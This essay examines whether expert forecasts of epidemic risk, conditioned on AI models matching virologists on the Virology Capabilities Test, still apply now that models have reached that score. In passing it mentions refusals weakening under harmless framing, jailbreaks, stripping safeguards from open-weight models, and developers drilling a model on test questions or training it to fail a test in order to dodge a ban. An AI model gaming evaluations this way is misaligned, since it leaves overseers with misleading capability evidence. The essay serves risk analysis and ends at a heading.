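# Whether risk estimates tied to an AI test score still hold once the score is reached

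## What it means to tie a risk estimate to a test score

A conditional estimate is an estimate of how likely harm is if a stated condition is met. In AI safety, the condition is often a test result. For example, researchers might ask experts how likely a disaster is if an AI model gets a particular score on a particular test. They ask experts because there are still few cases of AI-related harm to count.

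Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting lab experiments. The median respondent expected that to happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's model o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, before the study came out in July. The experts did give the 1.5% figure for this event, but it may not describe the yearly risk now, because most of them were presumably picturing a model of the 2030s and had to guess how it would reach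 that score and what else it would be able to do.

### A score is evidence of an ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The phenomenon is usually called the construct, which is the ability the test's designers want to measure, as distinct from the score.

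According to an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability being tested, so a model with a good mathematics score gets credit for mathematical reasoning in general. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales, because a benchmark measures something abstract, and only indirectly.

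A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading its score as a measure of the construct. The idea comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl formalised it, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that it applies directly to AI. Validity can fail for mundane reasons. Some benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. As Bean and colleagues point out, a good result on these questions doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Scores can also be too low. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review require a particular answer format, and a model can lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong format.

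That review covered 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers stop at 2024 and range from reasoning to code generation, so these figures don't show whether any particular virology or hacking test is sound, but they do make it unsafe to assume that someone has checked.

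*The Benchmark Trap* goes further and calls many benchmarks largely useless because they lack such evidence. That seems too strong for risk estimates, because a model that fails every question about lab troubleshooting is less worrying than one that answers most of them correctly, even if nobody can say by how much.

### The same score can change its meaning

Even a benchmark that starts out valid may not stay valid. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by OpenAI that scores on this test increasingly reflect how much of the underlying code repositories a model saw during training, rather than its general coding ability. Two models released a year apart could then have the same score but rather different abilities. This is construct drift, a change over time in what a given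 score indicates about the construct. It is a particular problem for conditional estimates, because an expert attaches a probability to the score at one date and someone else applies it at another.

A different problem is saturation, which occurs when the best models all score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues measure this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. A small result means the benchmark can't reliably distinguish the top models. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed high or very high saturation. The exact count depends on how much weight the measure gives to the number of test questions. Changing that weight barely affected the ranking of benchmarks but moved most of them into a different category.

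A test can still distinguish between models that score above human experts, so matching experts is not the same as saturation. Saturation isn't bad in itself, since on a valid test it may simply mean that models can do the task. It becomes a problem for a risk estimate when stronger models follow, because "matches the top virologists" remains true of all of them, and a saturated test can't show how far the newest ones exceed that level.

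### From a score to a harm

Even if the score measures the ability fairly, four steps lie between that ability and an epidemic or a crippled hospital network, and each can fail for its own reasons.

| Step | What has to be true | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| From score to ability | The model can do this kind of work on problems it hasn't seen | Leaked answers, training aimed at the test, unrepresentative questions |
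| From ability to what a person can do with the model | A user gets the help and is able to act on it | Refusals and filters, restricted access, lack of hands-on skill |
| From what a person can do to an attempt | Somebody who could cause harm also wants to, and tries | Very few people have the intent |
| From attempt to harm | The plan works in the physical world and the damage spreads | Materials and equipment, screening of orders, police, public health measures |

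The second step involves uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. A high score doesn't guarantee uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial with mid-2025 models in which novices with access to AI did no better at a set of lab tasks than novices with only the internet.

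Safeguards act at this step too, and the score doesn't reflect them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's expected harm by a factor for how its developer releases it. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and potentially higher for a model that anyone can download and modify. The values are their own guesses, but the structure is sensible because the same model, with the same score, carries a different risk depending on who can access it.

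For the later steps they use a formula that is common in risk analysis:

expected harm per year = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a successful attempt. P is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the chance of getting through one stage given that the earlier stages went well.

In an invented example, a plan has one stage that depends on information, with a 20% chance of success, and one that depends on physical work, with a 1% chance. Multiplied together, these give a 0.2% chance of overall success. If a model supplies all the information needed, the first stage rises to 100% and the total rises to 1%. That fivefold increase is large, but better information can't raise the total any further because the physical stage still has a 1% chance. Anterola and colleagues sort obstacles in roughly this way, into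 informational, physical and institutional ones, plus the tacit skill that people learn only by practice. They expect language models to help mainly with the informational ones.

An obstacle is weaker than it looks, though, if there are several ways round it. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. An analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the risk. A model can also raise N as well as P. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, partly because easy help may draw in people who would not otherwise have tried.

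Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers on most of this chain for one scenario, an epidemic started on purpose by one person or a very small group. If AI models enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, Righetti estimates that the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. It presumably rises less because most of the newly able people aren't trained biologists, and Righetti expects them to try far less often. The 1.05% estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15% to almost 13%.

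Righetti's condition is the result of a trial with human participants, plus an expert panel's judgment of the attack plans, rather than a benchmark score. The estimate therefore needn't assume that a good score translates into help for a real person. That makes it a better condition in this respect, but having to run the trial makes it much worse in practice.

### Why use a score at all

The main reason to tie a risk estimate to a benchmark score is convenience. Murray and colleagues reviewed the options. Uplift studies and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, give the fullest picture, but they are expensive, apply to one model at a time and go out of date quickly. Reports of real incidents are too scarce to support statistics and may reveal little about the next model. Benchmarks are cheap, widely available and comparable across models.

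A condition also has to be something that people can agree has happened. If the condition were "AI becomes really good at virology", experts would imagine different things and could argue for years about whether it had been met. Unlike the ability that matters for risk, a model matching the top team on a specific test has a date and a result that others can check.

Tying a risk estimate to a test score loses much of its appeal when the test is private. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

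### Three uses of a score as a condition

In a forecast, the condition specifies what the experts should imagine. Expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgments, then produces one number for that condition. The number depends on all four steps of the chain, but the experts mostly leave those steps unstated. If the real model differs from the one they imagined, it's hard to know which step to correct.

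A risk model sets out the steps that lead to harm and uses the test score to estimate each one separately. Murray and colleagues ask experts, for example, how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to a model could develop a given type of malware if a particular coding task is the hardest the model can solve. They aim for about five levels of difficulty for each step, fill in the values between them, and combine the steps by simulation. When a new model appears, an analyst looks up its score and reads off the risk. Corrections are easier than with a forecast because each step has its own number. Construct drift is still a problem, since the experts have to infer from one solved task what else the model can do. Murray and colleagues' baseline is the risk when attackers use little or no AI, whereas the 0.3% baseline in the epidemic forecast is what the experts expected without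 assuming the condition, given whatever AI progress they already had in mind.

The remaining use of test scores, helping a company decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, needs no probability. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company's frontier safety framework, its published policy on safeguards, requires stronger protections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call these rules if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use certain weapons, the developer tightens security and monitoring. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Doubt about a score can be enough to justify such a precaution, but it leaves a forecaster without a clear number.

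### Keep, change or ask again

Once a model reaches the score, those using the estimate can keep it, change it, or set it aside and ask the experts again.

Keeping the estimate is the first option to consider, because fairly plain facts can rule it out. The estimate can be kept if the model reached the stated score on the same test under the same rules, if it did so in a way similar to what the experts had in mind, such as through broad improvement rather than leaked answers, and if the skill carries over to real work. If one of these conditions fails, and it's reasonably clear which way the estimate is off and by how much, it makes sense to adjust it. Asking the experts again takes weeks or months of their scarce time, so it comes last, for cases where the model is so unlike the one they imagined that any adjustment would be a guess.

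## Reading the condition: the 2025 forecast of epidemic risk

Whether the 1.5% estimate still applies depends first on what the experts were estimating. "1.5% if AI matches the top virologists" is a fair summary, but it omits the year of the epidemic and the date of the test result, which both matter.

### The forecast

Williams and colleagues asked participants to estimate the risk in 2028 only, both without any assumption about AI capabilities and under 13 scenarios about them. Participants answered before April 2025, so they didn't have o3's virology results. The median expert estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matches the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Some other scenarios raised it by about as much. The generalist forecasters, chosen for their records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers.

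Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and hands-on lab biology, and the rest in only one of them. Some came from top molecular biology labs, others from biosecurity think tanks or from workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may worry about AI more than the average biologist, which could raise their estimates. But the generalists were recruited differently and gave similar answers, so recruitment probably isn't the main reason for the fivefold increase.

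The experts disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. The 95% interval around each median in the study's summary chart reflects only how precisely the survey locates the middle of the group, not how far apart the experts are. A later survey gives some idea of that spread. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people about almost the same event and also got a median of 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

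In the later survey, "human-caused" covers accidents, such as a lab leak, as well as deliberate releases. If the 2025 participants understood the term the same way, part of their 0.3% baseline is the risk of accidents, which AI might not change much. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents make up half of the baseline and their risk stays constant. The risk of a deliberate epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.35%, a ninefold increase. Someone who cares only about bioterrorism therefore can't just multiply their own baseline by five.

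### The test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention, built the VCT to measure practical help in the lab rather than textbook knowledge. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own lab work. Other experts reviewed these without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

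The VCT's questions cover methods useful for both beneficial and harmful work with viruses. SecureBio left out general lab techniques and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. So a high score means that a model can give good troubleshooting advice on standard methods, but the VCT doesn't test how to make a weapon.

The human baseline came from virologists, who each answered only questions in areas they had named as their specialties. They averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because these scores come from different sets of questions, SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person was given, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. The comparison favors the virologists, since none of them had to answer outside their field.

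Specialists got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. Each official answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at finding that consensus. Models are good at it, probably because they have learned from the writing of the whole field, so asking o3 is a bit like asking a group of experts. SecureBio also found a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and it wasn't obvious how to judge them. This makes small differences between the top scores hard to interpret.

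### Matching a team

None of this shows that o3 met the condition, because the experts' scenario involved a team rather than an individual. If models do well because they pool the knowledge of many people, a team that can pool its own knowledge is harder to outperform than an individual.

When the experts made their forecasts, nobody seems to have known how well a team of virologists would do on the test, so the experts had to guess what score a model would need to match one. An expert who thought a good team would score 80% was imagining a much stronger model than one who expected 40%. Williams and colleagues ran the team comparison after seeing the forecasts, because the risk estimates had made it important to know how close the models were. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a grant of $37,000 in March 2025 for measuring how a group of experts performs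 on the test. Five teams of virologists took part, and o3 matched the best of them.

The choice of human comparison changes the date by up to two years:

| Human comparison | First model known to reach it |
|---|---|
| The median virologist, on their own specialties | Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024 |
| The best of five teams | o3, by April 2025 |
| Every individual expert tested | Gemini 3.1 Pro, by April 2026 |

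Only the middle row is the condition for the 1.5% estimate, though "AI outperforms virologists" could describe any of the rows. Models had passed the median virologist before o3 existed. It's a little surprising that a model matched the best team before it beat every individual. Luck may be part of the explanation, since each individual answered only some of the questions and a few people will do unusually well on a short test.

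### Scores in 2026

Models have kept improving since o3. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT and outscored every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that later OpenAI model. The best models of late 2026 probably score somewhat higher.

Strong performance is no longer limited to models that a company keeps on its own servers. In November 2026 the American developer Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places it among the highest-performing models on the text-only part of the VCT. The forecast refers to the full test, in which about two thirds of the original questions include an image. Reflection AI also gives the full test as 279 questions rather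 than 322, so its scores may not be directly comparable with SecureBio's.

How testers count refusals can affect a model's score more than which questions they use. On a related SecureBio test about especially dangerous pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Opus 4 ranks near the bottom if refusals count as wrong answers and near the top if they are ignored. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off, so its 52.0% score reflects what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

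### Writing the condition out in full

The first step in using any conditional estimate is to state every part of the condition explicitly and to note beside each part what actually happened. Below is that comparison for the epidemic forecast.

| What to write down | In the 2025 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The harm and its date | A human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | Still in the future |
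| The test and its version | The VCT | SecureBio uses 322 questions, Reflection AI 279 |
| The score, and against whom | Matches the top team of virologists | o3 matched the best of five teams |
| The date of the result | First quarter of 2026 | By April 2025 |
| How the testers run the model | Left open in the study's summary | Filters off in some tests, on in others |
| Safeguards and access | Left open in the summary for this scenario | Companies protect some strong models, but anyone can download others |

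Most of the trouble comes from the last three rows. The date has two versions. In their summary, Williams and colleagues describe the results as "achieved" in the first quarter of 2026, while the Forecasting Research Institute, in its announcement of the study, describes the evaluation as "performed" in that quarter. If "achieved" means that models first reach the level in early 2026, they reached it about a year early. If the experts only had to imagine someone running the test in early 2026 and getting this result, then the result did not come early, because models at that time could clearly pass.

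The two rows that the summary leaves open are harder to settle afterwards. One expert may have imagined a model that anyone can question freely, and another a model that refuses most dangerous requests. Both would be answering the same question, and the median mixes their answers. A user of the estimate can't recover what each expert assumed, but can at least avoid describing the 1.5% as the risk "without safeguards" or "with current safeguards".

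Williams and colleagues think it likely that models have also met a second condition from the same study, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Adding the two increases together would be a mistake, because an expert who imagines a model that matches top virologists probably assumes it can also write good answers about biology, so the first increase already includes much of the second. The experts gave a separate probability for each scenario, and there is no simple way to combine these into a probability for both.

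### What early arrival does to the estimate

For the 1.5% estimate, the experts had to suppose that the result came in early 2026, although most of them expected results like this between 2030 and 2040. The date in the scenario is therefore about a year at most from the actual date, rather than five or more.

The gap in what the experts imagined could still be large. An expert who expects a result in 2033 and must suppose it happens in 2026 can explain the early date in two ways. AI in general may be moving much faster than expected, in which case the models of 2028 will be very strong. Or this one test may be easier than it looked, while the rest of AI is on schedule. The first explanation implies a higher risk than the second, and the 1.5% combines the two in unknown proportions.

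AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) notes that models were also close to experts on other tests of lab work. On ProtocolQA, a test about standard lab procedures, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%. This is better explained by broad progress than by a single easy test. But the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no benefit for novices, which suggests that troubleshooting questions demand less than real lab work.

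Early arrival could make the risk higher than 1.5% because defences have had less time to develop. AI Frontiers argues that good safeguards take months to build. A developer has to decide what its models should refuse, train them to refuse it, test the filters and add them to every product, all while the models are already public. This happened to some extent with the VCT, since models had outscored the median virologist about a year before SecureBio published the result. Slower defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, would have benefited even more from the extra years the experts expected.

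Because models met the condition early, they also have more time to improve before 2028. The condition sets a minimum, and models have already gone well past it. An expert who imagined a model just matching the top team in early 2026 would have allowed for about two years of further progress before 2028. There will actually be closer to three, and by then people may be able to download models as good at virology as the best closed ones of 2026.

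AI Frontiers goes much further and claims that public models with these skills increase the risk "by orders of magnitude", because they extend expertise from a few hundred top virologists to hundreds of millions of people. This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because it equates access to advice with the skill itself, and most of those people have no lab and no wish to start an epidemic. The median expert, who presumably considered such obstacles, expected a fivefold increase.

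The risk estimate could be too high if the model that met the condition was weaker than the one the experts imagined. They may have pictured an AI scientist of the 2030s that could plan and run a whole project, and o3 was far short of that when it matched the top team. Righetti identifies three technical barriers for a lone attacker: finding a virus that could cause an epidemic, making it in a lab, and carrying out the attack without being caught. The VCT mostly covers the second, and only the part that good advice can solve.

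People have also been slow to use this help. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part, almost all said that a model that matched them on such problems would speed up their research, but none said they currently used language models in their work. Attackers may adopt new tools faster than academics, but the answers show that a capability can exist for some time before many people rely on it. This is weaker evidence about 2028 than about 2025, since habits can change a lot in three years.

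Companies have added some protections since o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as having high capability in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards for them. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually gave only general answers to dangerous questions, and thinks this probably limits how much the model helps novices. It was less reassured about people with expertise, since they might benefit from high-level advice. Some refusals also weakened when testers presented a request as harmless, and SecureBio didn't systematically test how well the safeguards withstand determined attempts to get round them.

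Most reasons to lower the estimate concern the models that first met the condition, while the main reasons to raise it concern later models. Since the forecast is about 2028, the later models deserve more weight. Reaching the score early is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the 1.5% estimate, and on its own it is probably a reason to raise it. Evidence that skill on the VCT doesn't carry over to the lab would be a stronger reason to lower the estimate, and it would have mattered just as much if models had reached the score in 2035.

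### The safeguard estimates have a different condition

According to Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if certain protections were also in place. By these estimates, the protections would remove almost 90% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. They would also bring the risk back close to baseline if AI enabled only 10% of non-experts to do this.

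The 1.5% depends on how a model does on a test, whereas the 1.25% depends on what people can do in a lab with a model's help. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that safeguards would lower the 1.5% to 0.4%, or by the same proportion to about 0.5%.

The median risk estimate is slightly lower if half of non-experts could make influenza (1.25%) than if an AI does well on the test (1.5%), even though the first would surely be more alarming. The difference may just be noise, since expert judgments about such rare events aren't precise enough to separate the two figures. But the experts may also have taken the test score as a sign of much wider ability, perhaps including the ability to teach novices. In that case, 1.5% would be too high for a model that is good at the test and not much else.

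The 0.4% forecast is also conditional. The experts had to assume that the law required the most advanced models to stay closed, that developers protected them against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and that major economies made companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen both customers and orders. Keeping models closed matters because a developer can't keep its filters on a copy that someone else has downloaded. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can try to train that behaviour away. With a model like Beam available to download, the conditions for the 0.4% aren't met, however good the safeguards on closed models are.

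## The probability behind the estimate, with a worked example

The 1.5% estimate combines two judgments: how likely a model with the required score is to have a dangerous ability, and how likely an epidemic is if it does. Learning how a model reached the score mostly affects the first, so it helps to write them separately.

### Splitting the estimate

Let S be the event that a model reaches the score, C the existence of the dangerous ability, and H the harm. In the epidemic forecast, S is a model matching the top team of virologists by early 2026, and H is a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. C could be that, by 2028, some available model can guide a person with ordinary scientific training through the lab work needed to make a dangerous virus. (H is an event here, not an amount of harm as in the earlier formula for expected harm.)

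P(H|S) means the probability of H given S, which is the conditional estimate. It breaks down as follows:

P(H|S) = P(C|S) × P(H|C) + P(not C|S) × P(H|not C)

- P(C|S) is the chance that the ability exists, given that a model reached the score. Say it is 50%.
- P(H|C) is the risk of an epidemic that year if the ability exists. Say 2.8%.
- P(not C|S) is the chance that a model reached the score but the ability doesn't exist, which is the other 50%.
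- P(H|not C) is the risk if the ability doesn't exist, from lab accidents and from attackers without this kind of help. Say 0.2%.

The total is 0.5 × 2.8% + 0.5 × 0.2%, or 1.5%, which matches the experts' median. The inputs are illustrative and don't come from the survey, and many other combinations would give the same total.

The formula assumes that the score matters for the harm only through C, so once someone knows whether the ability exists, learning the score shouldn't change their estimate. This assumption can fail because a widely reported result might attract people who wouldn't otherwise have thought of using AI for an attack, or might push governments to screen DNA orders sooner. The score might also indicate other abilities, such as planning, that C leaves out. An analyst can fix this last problem by defining C more broadly. To allow for the other two, they would have to estimate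 P(H|C, S) and P(H|not C, S) instead. The formula would then always hold, but its inputs would be harder to estimate.

Ability is also a matter of degree, and the formula can include any number of levels by adding one product for each. For example, a 50% chance of no useful ability (0.2% risk), a 30% chance of partial ability (1% risk) and a 20% chance of full ability (5.5% risk) also give an overall risk of 1.5%. Two levels are enough for what follows.

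### If the score came from narrow training

Suppose it turns out that the developer got the score through narrow training, which raises scores on one kind of test without a matching gain in the wider ability. The score is the same, but it's weaker evidence of C. If P(C|S, narrow) is 10%, the estimate becomes:

0.1 × 2.8% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.46%

That is less than a third of the original, although nobody has learned anything new about viruses, attackers or defences.

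Often nobody outside the company is sure how the model reached the score. If there is a 50% chance that the model was trained narrowly, and the 1.5% applies if it wasn't, the estimate is 0.98%, halfway between the two figures.

This treats the 1.5% as an estimate for models without narrow training, as if the experts had never considered the possibility. If they had considered it, the 1.5% already includes a discount. Suppose they gave narrow training a 20% chance. Their 50% for P(C|S) would then be a weighted average of 10% with narrow training and 60% without it, and the risk without narrow training would be 1.76%. An even chance of narrow training would lower the estimate to 1.11%. If the experts had already assumed an even chance, the estimate should stay at 1.5%.

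The size of the change also depends on how an expert arrived at 1.5%. In each row below, the risk without the ability is 0.2%, and narrow training reduces the chance of the ability to 10%.

| Chance of the ability, given the score | Risk if the ability exists | Original estimate | Estimate after learning of narrow training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64% | 1.5% | 0.34% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0.46% |
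| 20% | 6.7% | 1.5% | 0.85% |

An expert who trusted the test has to lower their estimate more than one who doubted the test but was very worried about the ability. Both would have given the same answer in the survey, so that answer alone isn't enough to work out the correction.

### What the baseline implies

The 0.3% baseline is an average too. It covers futures in which a model reaches the score by early 2026 and futures in which none does:

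P(H) = P(S) × P(H|S) + P(not S) × P(H|not S)

If the ability can't exist unless a model reaches the score, the risk without the score is 0.2%. An expert who held all these views would have given S a probability of (0.3 − 0.2) / (1.5 − 0.2), or about 7.7%. That seems plausible, since most of the experts expected the result after 2030.

The implied 7.7% chance of S is sensitive to the risk without the score. Models might miss the score in early 2026 but gain the ability by 2028. If that possibility raises the risk without the score to 0.25%, the implied chance of S falls to 4%. The chance of S can't exceed 20%, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole baseline.

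On these figures, more than 90% of the weight in the 0.3% average is on futures in which no model has reached the score. Someone who knows that a model has reached it therefore shouldn't keep using 0.3% by default.

Survey medians needn't obey this rule, however. The rules of probability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* apply to one person's degrees of belief, while the 0.3% and the 1.5% are group medians that may come from different people. Three invented experts show what can happen:

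| | Chance of the score | Risk given the score | Risk without the score | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Expert 2 | 40% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Expert 3 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Median | 40% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Each expert's views are consistent, but no one could consistently hold all the median views, because a 40% chance of a 1.5% risk is 0.6%, twice the overall risk of 0.3%. So the 7.7% is a rough check that the published figures make sense together, not a finding about what the experts believed.

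### Nobody learns only the score

If an expert updates by what philosophers call conditionalization, their risk estimate becomes P(H|S) once a model reaches the score. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person lowers the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor. An expert who thought that broad improvement would be twice as likely as narrow training if a model reached the score would therefore still think so after one did.

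The rule applies only if the evidence is everything the person has just learned. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone is 90% confident that a liquid is acidic if litmus paper turns red in it. If the paper turns red and they learn nothing else, they should be 90% confident that the liquid is acidic. But if they also smell ammonium hydroxide, which is alkaline, the 90% no longer applies.

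AI test results nearly always come with other information that could change the probability of C. People who heard that o3 had matched the virologists also learned the date, the developer and how people could use the model. A technical report may describe the training, and other tests show what else the model can do.

The principle of total evidence, as Schurz states it, is that a person should condition on all the relevant evidence available to them. Schurz traces it to Carnap (1950), among others. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, illustrates it with two inferences about a man called Jones, each using only part of the information about his age. Together, the information puts him between 55 and 60, so neither inference is legitimate on its own. Suppes also notes that if Jones is a personal acquaintance, it may be impossible to set out everything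 one knows about him. The same is true of a well-known AI model, but an analyst can concentrate on facts that would change either the chance of the ability or the risk given the ability.

The way information is revealed can also affect the probability. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. If the host knows where the car is and always opens an unchosen door with a goat, the contestant's door still has a one-third chance of hiding the car, and the other closed door has a two-thirds chance. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain that the mistake of judging the two doors equally likely comes from ignoring the protocol, here the host's rule for choosing a door. Conditioning works once the calculation includes the protocol, though the protocol's probabilities aren't always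 clear.

A developer's choice of which results to publish is also a protocol. Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that a model has the dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes any given virology test 80% of the time, and a model without it passes 20% of the time. If the model passes one test chosen in advance, the chance that it has the ability rises to 50%. Now suppose the developer runs five tests and announces only that the model passed at least one. If the results are independent given whether the model has the ability, a model without it would pass at least one test 67% of the time, so the chance that the model has the ability rises only to 27%. With the earlier figures, the risk is about 0.9% instead of 1.5%.

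The epidemic forecast mostly avoids this problem, because the survey specified the VCT before anyone had compared models with a team. But the survey had 12 other scenarios about AI capabilities, and looking only at those that have come true leaves out evidence. The evidence should include the lab trial that found no benefit for novices as well as o3's score.

### When conditional probabilities stay fixed

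The philosopher Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, gives an exact test for whether conditionalization is appropriate. Let p be a person's probabilities before the news and q their probabilities afterwards. Moving from p(H) to p(H|S) is right if and only if:

- q(S) = 1, so the person is now certain of S
- q(H|S) = p(H|S), so S has the same relevance to H as it did before

The equality of the conditional probabilities is called rigidity, and it has to hold for every proposition H for the rule to work across all of a person's beliefs. Jeffrey calls rigidity "the ghost of the defunct condition of total evidence". In the worked example, the analyst is certain of S, but rigidity fails because the analyst learned about the training at the same time. The risk given the score was 1.5% before the news and is 0.46% afterwards.

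Jeffrey thought that conditionalization often doesn't apply, partly because people can't always put their evidence into words. Suppose someone is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, and they think the reader is equally likely to be Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. When they hear the voice, they become about 90% sure that it's Gielgud, but they couldn't describe what convinced them. They can still update their other beliefs by combining their old conditional probabilities with their new confidence in each reader. If H is that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, the rule is:

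q(H) = q(Olivier) × p(H|Olivier) + q(Gielgud) × p(H|Gielgud)

This works as long as the voice changed only their view of who was reading, not their view of whether either man loved Leigh.

The 0.46% comes from the same rule, with "ability" and "no ability" in place of the two actors. An analyst who has read the technical report, tried the model and talked to virologists may be unable to explain exactly why they now give C a 10% chance, but they can still put that figure into the formula.

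They do have to check that the other figures still hold. Learning that anyone can download the model would probably change the 2.8% risk given the ability, while learning how a developer trained it probably wouldn't. If the risk doubled to 5.6%, a 50% chance of the ability would give an estimate of 2.9%. An early date can also raise the risk given the ability, because it leaves less time to prepare defences. A correction based only on training could therefore lower the estimate when the full evidence would raise it.

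### Observing a high score and producing one

The 1.5% is the risk given that a model reaches the score. The risk can be very different if somebody deliberately raises the score.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* illustrates the general point with Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and to get a migraine, but bananas don't cause migraines. On a day when she happens to eat a banana, Cheryl has a 65% chance of a migraine. If she eats one as a deliberate intervention, regardless of her potassium level, the chance is 26%, the same as on an average day. The first figure is written P(migraine|banana) and the second P(migraine|do(banana)), where "do" means that someone has set the value from outside.

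A test score can work like the banana. Broad skill in biology tends to raise both a model's score and the risk. If a developer drills a model on the test's questions and changes nothing else, the score goes up but the chance of the ability stays the same. On the figures used so far, that chance is 7.7% × 50%, or about 3.8%, and the risk is 0.3%. So P(H|do(S)) equals the baseline, and P(H|S) is five times as high. In practice, narrow training usually teaches some useful skill too, which the 10% in the worked example allows for.

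*Conditioning and Intervening*, by Glymour and Meek, describes the difference as one between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings it about. On this view, an analyst who knows that the developer drilled the model can include that fact in their evidence and get the right answer by ordinary conditioning. They go wrong if they don't know about the drilling and treat the score as if it had arisen in the usual way.

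The distinction also matters for policy. Suppose a government reads the forecast and bans models that match top virologists on the VCT. Developers could comply by removing dangerous knowledge from their models, which would probably reduce the risk. They could also train the models to answer this test badly, which would hardly change the risk. The government can't learn from the forecast which of these would happen.

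### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

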